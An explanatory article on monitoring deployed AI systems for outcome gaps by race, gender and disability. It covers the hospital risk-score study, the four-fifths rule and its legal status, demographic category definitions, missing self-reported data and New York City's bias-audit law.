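# Subgroup monitoring of AI systems: measuring outcomes by race, gender and other attributes

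## What subgroup monitoring is and what it measures

Subgroup monitoring means repeatedly comparing a deployed AI system's outcomes across demographic groups, such as those defined by gender, race, age or disability. Organisations do this because an average over everyone can hide a system that works badly for some groups. Employers, hospitals, lenders and public agencies use AI systems to rank applicants, flag patients, set loan terms and answer questions. The arithmetic of monitoring them is simple, but deciding what to compare is harder. The best-known example of this difficulty is a hospital algorithm in the United States.

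*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for high-risk care management, a program that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and closer coordination of their care. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm gave every patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the program, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

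The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score, using the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. If the score tracked the need for care equally well in both groups, Black and white patients with the same score would be equally sick on average, but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed worse health among Black patients than among white patients with the same score.

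The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its fault lay in its target, the quantity it was trained to predict. The manufacturer had chosen the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to care and strained relations with doctors. An accurate cost forecast therefore understated how sick Black patients were. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and warns that an audit can miss this kind of fault if it begins after the target has been chosen.

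The study gives three estimates of how much a better target would have changed. The most famous comes from a simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Ragnedda and Ruiu present that rise as the effect of replacing cost with need, but it did not come from a retrained model. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group with total cost as the target and 26.7 percent with chronic conditions as the target. The manufacturer also confirmed the original finding on 3.7 million of its own insured patients, and a target that combined health with cost then cut the excess illness among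 Black patients at a given score by 84 percent.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the program. If the program had enrolled the same number of people but chosen those with the worst predicted health, 29.2 percent would have been Black.

### Who does the monitoring, and of whom

The hospital here is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on or for people. The manufacturer is the provider, the organisation that builds or supplies it. The hospital had the data needed to find the gap, which were scores, health outcomes and patients' race. Explaining the gap also required knowing what the system was trained to predict, and the manufacturer was needed to fix it at the source.

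A provider can test for gaps before release, using whatever data it has. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, argues that such testing cannot find every problem and that organisations also need to check results once real people use the system. Monitoring is the checking done after release. In health care, *Dissecting racial bias* is widely known, but *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that no agreed quantitative method exists for routinely checking deployed models.

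The data can include both people the system judges and people it serves. For example, a screening tool may score job applicants, often without their knowledge, while a chatbot may give tax advice to people who ask for it. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, covers both groups and gives an example of how they overlap. A face-recognition check that locks Black users out of their accounts more often than other users provides them with worse service and also makes adverse decisions about them.

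Three kinds of outcome are worth measuring. The first is who gets selected, for example for an interview, a loan or a care program. The second is how well the system works for someone, including how often it makes mistakes about them. Bogen gives the example of a plagiarism detector that wrongly flags students whose first language is not English. The third is what the system tells a person, for example whether a careers chatbot suggests a lower opening salary to women than to men with the same experience. This is the hardest to measure, because somebody must first decide what makes one answer worse than another. It also differs from how a system depicts groups in general, such as when an image search for "CEO" returns mostly men, because that depends on the pictures and not on who is searching.

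### The basic measures

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, so the rate is 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

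That number is the threshold in the four-fifths rule of American employment law. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted with three other federal bodies. Enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio above 0.8. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would be 0.78 if one fewer had advanced.

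A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it is based on only a few people, which significance tests can help determine. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, while other laws cover age and disability.

Selection rates also don't measure whether people deserved to be selected, so they can be badly misleading, as they were for the hospital algorithm. Black patients were about 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the automatic cut-off, so their selection rate was higher than that of white patients, whose impact ratio was about 0.63. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would have concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients. The researchers found the bias against Black patients when they added a measure of need.

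Measures of that sort require knowing the truth about each person, or something close to it. Suppose the employer somehow learns which of the 200 applicants could do the job:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, advanced | 40 | 32 |
| Suitable, rejected | 10 | 12 |
| Unsuitable, advanced | 10 | 8 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 40 | 48 |

The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom the tool advances, which is 20 percent for men (10 of 50) and 14 percent for women (8 of 56). The false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom the tool rejects, which is 20 percent for men and 27 percent for women. Which error harms the person being assessed depends on how the tool is used. For example, a false positive in hiring benefits the applicant, but in fraud detection it means someone is falsely accused.

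Calibration means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. If R is the score and Y the outcome, the average of Y among men with score R equals the average of Y among women with score R. The tool in the example has only two scores, advance and reject. Of the people it advances, 80 percent of the men (40 of 50) and 80 percent of the women (32 of 40) are suitable. Of those it rejects, 20 percent are suitable in both groups, so the tool is perfectly calibrated. The hospital algorithm was close to calibrated when Y was cost but far from it when Y was health.

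### Why the measures conflict

So a perfectly calibrated tool turns away suitable women more often than suitable men, because 50 percent of the men are suitable and 44 percent of the women are. These shares are called base rates.

One might try to repair this by giving women the men's error rates, so that the tool advances 80 percent of suitable women and 20 percent of unsuitable ones. On average that advances 35.2 suitable and 11.2 unsuitable women. Now only 76 percent of the women who advance are suitable, against 80 percent of the men, and calibration is gone. The selection rates, 46 and 50 percent, still differ too. In general, if p is the base rate, t the share of suitable people who advance and f the false positive rate, then

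share of advanced people who are suitable = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If t and f are the same in both groups but p differs, the answer also differs unless f is zero. Error rates and calibration can therefore both match across groups only when the base rates match or the tool makes no mistakes. Even a tool that made no mistakes would advance 50 men and 44 women, so selection rates would still differ.

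Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can satisfy all such conditions at once, and they chose calibration for health because the program existed to serve people with complex health needs. A deployer has to make the same kind of choice and justify it by the system's purpose. It also has to ask where its ground-truth labels came from. If suitability in the table means a good rating from a supervisor, and supervisors rate women more harshly, then the six-point difference in base rates partly reflects earlier bias, even if the tool is perfectly calibrated to those ratings.

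### A disparity is not yet discrimination

A disparity is a difference between groups in some measured outcome, whatever its cause. The ten-point gap in the hiring example could arise because the tool marks down applicants with career breaks, because the job advertisement reached women who had less experience than the men, or by chance. Calling the gap discrimination adds a claim about why it exists and whether the organisation can justify it.

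American employment law distinguishes the two fairly explicitly. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break the law unintentionally by requiring a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test when neither had much to do with performing the job and both shut out Black workers. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, sets out the three steps such a claim now follows. The complainant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally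 effective alternative with less impact. A computed gap is only part of the evidence needed for the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court rejected a case built on the racial make-up of an Alaskan cannery's jobs because raw percentages did not identify which hiring practice had produced the disparity.

Under the 1978 guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, typically with evidence that it predicts performance or reflects the content of the job. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements might apply to AI hiring tools. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and that disparate-impact liability should apply only to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Its central argument is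 that an employer that fears liability for a gap between groups will be tempted to close it by making decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters outscored the others, and then lost the resulting case in the Supreme Court.

That worry applies directly to monitoring, because an organisation that measures a gap then has to decide what to do about it, but it is a weaker objection to the measuring itself. In the hospital case, the remedy was to predict a better target, and the new models excluded race from their inputs, as the old one had.

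The four-fifths rule may not last as a federal standard. An executive order had already directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The guidelines were still in effect when the June opinion appeared, but the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists their repeal among the agency's plans. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, evidently these, has gone to the White House for review. The underlying law remains in place. The opinion does not amend Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, or end private claims or claims under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

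### The work involved

Monitoring involves five tasks, and the hospital study illustrates each reasonably well. The first is defining the groups. Obermeyer and colleagues counted as Black any patient who identified as Black, including those who also gave another race, and counted as white only patients who gave no other race or ethnicity. This made the comparison clean but did not show patients with mixed identities separately.

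Someone then has to assign each person to a group. The hospital's records contained self-reported group data, but many organisations have none and must ask people for it or estimate it. The next step is to compute the gap between groups, which requires choosing which outcome to compare, how to measure the gap, and how much difference to attribute to chance.

The organisation then has to repeat the measurements. The hospital figures describe one algorithm and one set of patients between 2013 and 2015, and a new target, a software update or a change in the patient population would require new figures. The organisation also has to protect the data throughout, since a file that links people's race to their illnesses can do harm if misused. The researchers could not publish the patient records behind their study, so they released a synthetic dataset instead, along with the analysis code.

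## How race, gender and other groups are defined

Obermeyer and colleagues grouped hospital patients by self-reported race. They could instead have used the race that nurses perceived, grandparents' birthplaces or skin tone, each of which would have produced somewhat different groups. Different definitions of gender and disability also produce different groups. The definition affects the size of each group and can affect whether a gap between groups appears.

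### Several things called race

*The multiple dimensions of race* (Roth, 2016) distinguishes six things that researchers measure as race. Racial identity is how people think of themselves. Self-classification is the box they tick on a form, which can differ from their identity if no box fits. Observed race is the race other people assign to someone, and reflected race is the race that person believes others assign to them. Phenotype means physical features such as skin tone and hair. Ancestry means where a person's ancestors came from, according to family history or a DNA test.

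A person's race can be recorded differently depending on how it is measured, without any of the records being mistaken. For example, a woman with a Dominican father and an Irish American mother might think of herself as Afro-Latina but tick "Hispanic" on a form that allows only one answer. Recruiters who read her surname, O'Brien, might assume she is white, and some might change their minds when they meet her. Roth describes these dimensions of race as distinct but correlated variables, and warns that the choice between them can significantly change findings about inequality. The two that matter most for monitoring are self-identified race, which is the answer a person gives when asked, and perceived race, which is the race others assign from a name, a photograph or a meeting.

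Recorded race can also change during a person's life. *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) used a survey that began in 1979 with 12,686 Americans aged 14 to 22 and re-interviewed them every year or two. In almost every round until 1998, the interviewer recorded the person's race as black, white or other at the end of the interview. The label changed between consecutive rounds 6 percent of the time, and 20 percent of the sample had at least one change. Recording mistakes probably explain only part of this, because interviewers recorded gender at the same point and that label changed only about 0.3 percent of the time.

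Some labels were much more stable than others. Interviewers gave the same label in the next round to 98.3 percent of people recorded as black and 95.8 percent of those recorded as white, but to only 52.6 percent of those recorded as "other". Most of the people who lost the "other" label were recorded as white instead. People's own answers showed a similar pattern. Of those who identified as black in 1979, 98.4 percent did so again in 2002. Of those who had given an origin that was neither black nor European, 57 percent identified as white in 2002. Some of that shift is due to changes in the form. The 1979 card listed 28 origins, such as Cuban and English, with no box for "white", while the 2002 survey asked about race and Hispanic origin separately.

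Saperstein and Penner also claimed, more controversially, that changes in social position help cause changes in recorded race. Among people recorded as the same race in the previous round, having ever been poor lowered the odds of being recorded as white by about 30 percent, and having a college degree raised them by 38 percent. Kramer and colleagues and Alba and colleagues objected that recording errors could produce this pattern and that most of the changes were among people whom American racial categories fit badly.

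Saperstein and Penner's reply, *Still Searching for a True Race?* (2016), partly answers them. Removing one-off changes, which are the most likely to be errors, left the estimates much the same. But 87 percent of people who had reported a Hispanic origin received at least one discrepant label, compared with 8 percent of everyone else, so the changes are indeed concentrated in one group. In stricter models that compared each person only with themselves at other times, poverty was no longer associated with a lower chance of being recorded as white, but long unemployment was still associated with a slightly higher chance of being recorded as black. Status does seem to affect how people judge race from a face. In an experiment that Saperstein and Penner ran with psychologists, participants categorised the same faces differently depending on whether the person wore a business suit or a janitor's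 coveralls. The survey is weaker evidence that status changes a person's recorded race over the years.

The figures on Hispanic Americans are the most troubling for monitoring. The survey's original screening classed 1,437 people as Hispanic, but only 467 of them (32 percent) identified themselves as Hispanic in both 1979 and 2002. Among people who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, those who had been on welfare or unemployed for a long time were more likely to still identify as Hispanic in 2002. An organisation that asks people their ethnicity today would therefore miss some of the more successful people of Hispanic descent, and the group's average would look worse than if everyone of that descent were included.

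### Matching the measure to the mechanism

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, the political scientists Sen and Wasow (2016) offer a way to choose among these measures by treating race as a collection of separable elements. A summary on Wasow's page *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (2015) lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples. Researchers cannot randomly assign a person's race, which makes its effects hard to study as a whole, but they can study its elements. Sen and Wasow propose two designs. One exposes decision-makers to a racial cue, such as a name. The other looks within a single group at variation in an element that can change, for example by comparing Black applicants from different neighbourhoods.

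*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) similarly recommends studying perceptions of race or sex instead of the traits themselves. A perception happens at a particular moment, such as when a prosecutor first opens a file, so a researcher can separate what came before it from what came after.

A disparity can look smaller when race is measured differently from how a tool responds to it. Suppose a hiring screen advances 50 percent of applicants whose names people read as white and 30 percent of those whose names people read as Black, and otherwise treats applicants identically. The gap by perceived race is 20 points, and the impact ratio is 0.6. Suppose also that half of the Black applicants and 5 percent of the white applicants have names that people read as Black. When applicants are grouped by self-identified race, the tool advances 40 percent of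 Black applicants and 49 percent of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule.

If a is the share of Black applicants with such names and b is the share of white applicants with them, then

gap by self-identified race = (a − b) × gap by perceived race

In the example, the measured gap is (0.50 − 0.05) × 20, or 9 points. This is less than half the actual gap because the organisation used the wrong measure, even though every applicant answered the race question truthfully.

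It is also a mistake to use perceived race when a tool harms people through their history. If a tool marks down graduates of poorly funded schools, it does so whatever their names suggest, so sorting applicants by name would make the gap between racial groups harder to see. The hospital algorithm also affected people through their history, so self-identified race was a sensible measure. Airbnb, by contrast, uses perceived race because it wants to know how hosts react to a guest's name and photograph.

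Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) write in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that labels assigned by other people are generally less accurate than self-reports, and that some attributes, such as sexuality, can't be determined from a photograph at all. But small, carefully labelled datasets suit cases where discrimination probably depends on how someone looks to others. Where it isn't known how the discrimination works, it makes sense to collect both self-reports and labels from other people. *Making the Most of Multiple Measures* sets out four ways to analyse two dimensions of race in the same study, using data from an American survey that followed adolescents into adulthood.

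### Skin tone and the Gender Shades study

Skin tone is usually the first thing to measure in testing a face-recognition system or a tool that looks for cancer in photographs of moles, because a camera records reflected light. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the best-known scale in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet treatment. It sorts skin by how readily it burns and tans. It originally had four types, all for white skin, and dermatologists later added two for brown and black skin.

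In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used this scale to test three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and labelled each face as lighter or darker. They chose skin tone over race because racial categories vary between countries and people of one race can look very different. The systems misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8 percent for Microsoft's system, 34.5 percent for Face++'s and 34.7 percent for IBM's. Measuring errors by skin tone or gender alone would have understated the problem, which was worst for darker-skinned women.

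Those figures are out of date. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier.

Half of the types on the Fitzpatrick scale describe fairly light skin, so it separates darker tones poorly. In 2022 Google released a ten-shade alternative developed by the sociologist Ellis Monk. It covers darker skin in more detail, but the lighting in a photograph and the labeller's judgement still affect the result. Skin tone is also not a substitute for race in general. A South Asian man and a Black man can have the same skin tone, and an audit that groups them together will not detect a system that fails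 on particular hairstyles or treats their names differently.

### Official categories

Most organisations take their racial categories from government forms, partly so that they can compare their figures with the census. In the United States, these categories come from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issues to federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces its history. The 1977 version had four racial categories and separately distinguished Hispanic from non-Hispanic origin. It placed people of mixed background in "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", which defined their race by how others perceived them. The 1997 revision preferred self-identification, split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two and allowed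 people to choose more than one race.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) changed the form again. The new standard works as follows:

- One question covers both race and ethnicity, and people can choose as many answers as apply.
- The seven main categories are American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White.
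- By default, agencies must also collect detail within each category, such as Chinese or Filipino within Asian.

The combined question followed a Census Bureau experiment in which people were more likely to answer when one question covered both topics. But such changes also alter who is counted in each group. Under the 1997 standard, an American with Egyptian parents counted as white, but the same person now has a separate category. The share of Americans who reported two or more races rose from 2.9 percent in 2010 to 10.2 percent in 2020, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026). The Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of that rise to changes in how it designed the questions and coded the answers. An employer that compared its records across those years could wrongly attribute differences caused by a new form to changes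 in its workforce.

The 2024 standard is still in force, as the Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed, but its future is doubtful. The office also gave agencies more time to comply, until September 28, 2029 according to the law firm Ogletree. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their compliance plans. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried the first public confirmation that officials were considering not using the new categories. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* has since reported that the Census Bureau dropped its own plans for better data on race and ethnicity.

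In September 2026 the administration proposed that the 2030 census stop asking about race and ethnicity, which every census has covered since 1790, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Contreras notes that the Census Bureau could use government records instead, and that other federal surveys could still ask. The bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts without people's own answers. The campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 public comments. The bureau must send its list of census topics to Congress by April 1, 2027. If it assigns race from records, employers and lenders that ask people directly would be comparing self-identified race with a benchmark based partly on those records.

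The United Kingdom uses different categories from the United States. The 2021 census in England and Wales asked for people's "ethnic group" and gave 19 boxes under five headings: Asian, Black, Mixed or Multiple, White, and Other. Unlike on the American form, people had to choose one box, so there were boxes for particular mixtures, such as White and Black Caribbean. Under White, the form also separated groups that American forms usually combine, including Irish, Roma, and Gypsy or Irish Traveller. It had no Hispanic box, and an Egyptian immigrant would probably have ticked Arab, under Other. A company that monitors the same AI system in London and New York therefore cannot simply merge its figures, even for categories with the same name.

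French data-protection law goes further and prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. In 2007 the Constitutional Council held that studies of diversity could use objective facts, such as names or birthplaces, but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. Official researchers therefore rely largely on nationality and on where people and their parents were born. These data identify immigrants and their children reasonably well. But a Black Parisian whose grandparents came from Senegal and whose parents were born in France looks the same in these data as a white Parisian with French-born parents, although a recruiter may treat the two very differently.

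### Sex and gender

Many forms ask only whether someone is male or female. McCullough and Villeneuve point out in *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* that this can erase transgender and gender non-conforming job applicants from the data and hide any bias against them. A common alternative is the two-step question, which asks for the person's sex as recorded at birth and then their current gender, with options beyond male and female. Researchers identify transgender people by comparing the answers, so respondents don't have to recognise or accept the word "transgender".

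Asking about both sex and gender also lets an organisation choose the comparison it needs. In Britain, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, but the Act separately protects people who have undergone or propose to undergo gender reassignment. For a voice assistant that misunderstands high-pitched voices, the pitch of the voice may be more useful than either answer.

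The 2021 census in England and Wales asked about sex, then asked people aged 16 and over whether the gender they identified with was the same as their sex registered at birth. Those who answered no could write in their gender identity. About 262,000 people, or 0.5 percent, answered no, but 118,000 of them did not write one in. The share who answered no was highest, at 1.5 percent, in Newham, a London borough where many people speak English as a second language.

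The sociologist Michael Biggs argued that many people with limited English misunderstood the question, which combines two unfamiliar ideas in one sentence. The pattern in Newham and the missing write-in answers fit that explanation, although some transgender people may have preferred not to give details. In 2024 the Office for National Statistics, which runs the census, asked the statistics regulator to remove the figures' accredited status, and the regulator agreed.

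A two-step question identifies transgender people by asking for their sex assigned at birth and their current gender. Because the group is small, even a low error rate among everyone else can distort its results. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 people are transgender and that 0.3 percent of the others tick a wrong box in one of the two questions. About 300 people who are not transgender would then be counted in the group, and any difference in how an AI system treats transgender people would look much smaller than it is. Some surveys reduce such errors by asking people to confirm their answers when the two differ.

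### Disability

Disability has no single definition, and the number of people counted as disabled depends heavily on the definition used. The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, asks yes-or-no questions about serious difficulty with activities such as hearing, seeing and walking. In 2023 the bureau proposed replacing them with questions that offered four answers, from "no difficulty" to "cannot do at all", and counting only people who reported at least "a lot of difficulty" as disabled. In its tests, the change lowered the share of people counted as disabled from 13.9 to 8.1 percent. The bureau withdrew the plan in 2024 after disability groups objected.

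American disability law uses a broader definition than either set of questions. It covers people who have an impairment that substantially limits a major activity, have a record of one, or are regarded by others as having one, which parallels perceived race. For an AI system, the best definition again depends on how the system might disadvantage people. If a video-interview tool misreads people who stammer, comparing all disabled applicants with everyone else may barely show it, because most disabled people don't stammer. Asking applicants whether they have difficulty speaking would be more informative.

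### The case against fixed categories

Some critics argue that even better categories would misrepresent what race and gender are. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) criticize fairness researchers for treating race as a fixed attribute of a person. They see race as a set of unequal relations that institutions created and still maintain. They accept that researchers may still measure race, but want them to distinguish its dimensions and consider how a category arose before relying on it.

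Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial Categories in Machine Learning*, argue that an organisation that ignores race can't detect racial inequality, but one that builds systems around racial categories helps to entrench those categories. They propose using machine learning to look for patterns of segregation in data such as where people live and whom they know, and then checking for fairness between the segregated groups it finds.

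In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) criticise causal models, which treat sex as a trait that produces effects such as lower pay. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, so a model can't hold them constant and still isolate "sex". An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) similarly argues that the dominant method in research on race "rests on logic that does not work". *Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues more modestly that the usual conditions for inferring a cause often fail for race, so researchers may reasonably withhold judgement on whether race is a cause.

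The usual reply to critics of racial and gender categories is that discrimination works through them, however crude they are. A recruiter who rejects applicants because they are Black is sorting people by race, and discrimination law names race and sex as protected grounds. Andrus and Villeneuve agree with the critics that demographic data reduce complex social concepts to simple variables, but they accept that such data can help establish claims of unfairness.

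In the hiring example from the first section, the tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Suppose that 20 of the women, and none of the men, had taken career breaks to raise children, and that the tool rejected all 20. Among applicants without breaks, it advanced 50 percent of both sexes. A causal analyst might adjust for career breaks and report that sex had no direct effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that leaving work to raise children is part of women's position in the labour market, so adjusting for it removes the effect the analyst set out to measure. This is a strong objection to the adjusted figure, but it doesn't apply to the original ten-point gap, because we can count who advanced without a theory of what sex causes.

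The hospital case partly supports both sides. Self-reported race, an ordinary fixed category, was enough to reveal the gap in health but not to explain it. The probable causes, such as strained relations with doctors, are the kind of social relations that Hanna and colleagues want researchers to study. Benthall and Haynes's method might have pointed to barriers to care sooner if those barriers followed neighbourhood lines. But it would have grouped a Black patient in a mostly white suburb with her neighbours, even if her doctors treated her worse than they treated her neighbours.

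The reply also has a weakness, because it defends the categories that people discriminate by, which official lists may not include. Suppose an American employer still uses the 1997 categories, and 2 percent of the applicants it counts as white are of Middle Eastern descent. If its screening tool advances 25 percent of them and 50 percent of other white applicants, the overall white rate is 49.5 percent. The tool has halved these applicants' chances, but the overall rate is only half a percentage point lower as a result. The critics are right that the old category hid the problem, but the employer needs an additional category to find it.

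## Asking people which group they belong to

Once an employer has chosen its categories, it still has to find out which applicants belong to each one. The most direct way is to ask them, but many people leave the questions blank. If those people fared differently from the ones who answered, the measured gap between groups will be wrong.

### How organisations collect the answers

Employers usually ask these questions at the end of the application form, make them optional and keep the answers away from whoever decides on the application. Asking on the form reaches everyone who applies, and it collects the answers before anyone knows the outcome, so a rejection can't put people off answering.

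In a separate voluntary survey, an organisation can ask for more detail and explain why it wants the information, but response rates can be very low. Only 6 percent of the people invited to take one LinkedIn survey answered it. Optional questions leave gaps in other settings too. For example, pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games, lacked race data for some people.

An organisation can also link its results to existing records, such as a hospital's registration file or a company's personnel system. This spares people another form, but some people will be missing from those records. A personnel system, for example, has no data on rejected applicants. Linked records may also mix different measures of race. Under federal mortgage rules, if an applicant meets a loan officer in person and doesn't state their race, the officer records it based on appearance or surname, so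 the lender's file combines self-identified and perceived race.

People leave these questions blank because no box fits them, they are in a hurry, or they fear that someone will use the answer against them. That fear has some basis. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which employers' diversity statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal their background, which then exposed them to biased decisions. Recruiters don't normally see the answers to monitoring questions, but applicants can't check that.

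### When missing answers distort a comparison

A low response rate doesn't necessarily bias the results. What matters is whether, within each group, the people who answer had the same outcomes as the people who don't. Suppose a screening tool assesses 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants and advances 380 and 500 of them. The true impact ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. The employer, however, can only compute the ratio for applicants who stated their race:

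| Who states their race | Black selection rate | White selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 38% | 50% | 0.76 |
| 50% of Black and 80% of white applicants, whatever their outcome | 38% | 50% | 0.76 |
| 90% of those who advanced, 50% of those rejected | 52% | 64% | 0.82 |
| 90% of those who advanced, 40% of rejected Black and 60% of rejected white applicants | 58% | 60% | 0.97 |

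If Black applicants answer less often but their outcomes don't affect who answers, the selection rates stay correct on average. The employer would underestimate how many Black people applied, and its figures would be noisier, but the ratio between the selection rates would still be about right.

If people who advanced answer more often than those who were rejected, both selection rates come out too high and the ratio between them moves towards 1. This could easily happen if the employer asks again at the interview stage, which rejected applicants never reach. In the example, the ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.82, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. If rejected Black applicants are also less willing to answer than rejected white applicants, the gap almost disappears.

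Statisticians call answers "missing completely at random" if the blanks are unrelated to anything about the person. Answers are "missing at random", a confusing name, if the blanks depend only on things the organisation has recorded, such as the job or the outcome. They are "missing not at random" if the blanks also depend on something it hasn't recorded, such as the person's race.

When answers are missing at random, reweighting can correct the figures. The employer knows the outcome of every application, including those with no race stated, so it knows that 90 percent of successful applicants and 50 percent of rejected applicants answered. It then counts each successful respondent as 1/0.9 people and each rejected respondent as 1/0.5, or two, people. The 342 successful Black respondents count as 380 people and the 310 rejected Black respondents count as 620, which restores the true success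 rate of 38 percent.

The same method fails if rejected Black and white applicants answer at different rates. The employer sees only that about 49 percent of all rejected applicants answered, so it gives Black and white respondents the same weights. The ratio comes out at 0.95, almost as wrong as before. The employer can't detect the mistake from its records, because they don't show the race of the people who left the question blank.

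### What New York City requires

The largest public record of this problem comes from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first jurisdiction in the world to make employers audit commercial hiring software for bias. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interprets "substantially" narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law also covers only people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion, so it doesn't apply when a recruiter uses AI to search a bank of résumés for people to invite.

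An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

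The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. According to the agency's list of frequently asked questions, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the published summary must include:

- the date of the audit and an explanation of where its data came from;
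- the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio for each group;
- the number of people the tool assessed whose group is unknown;
- the date on which the employer began using the tool.

The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to do anything about a poor one, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

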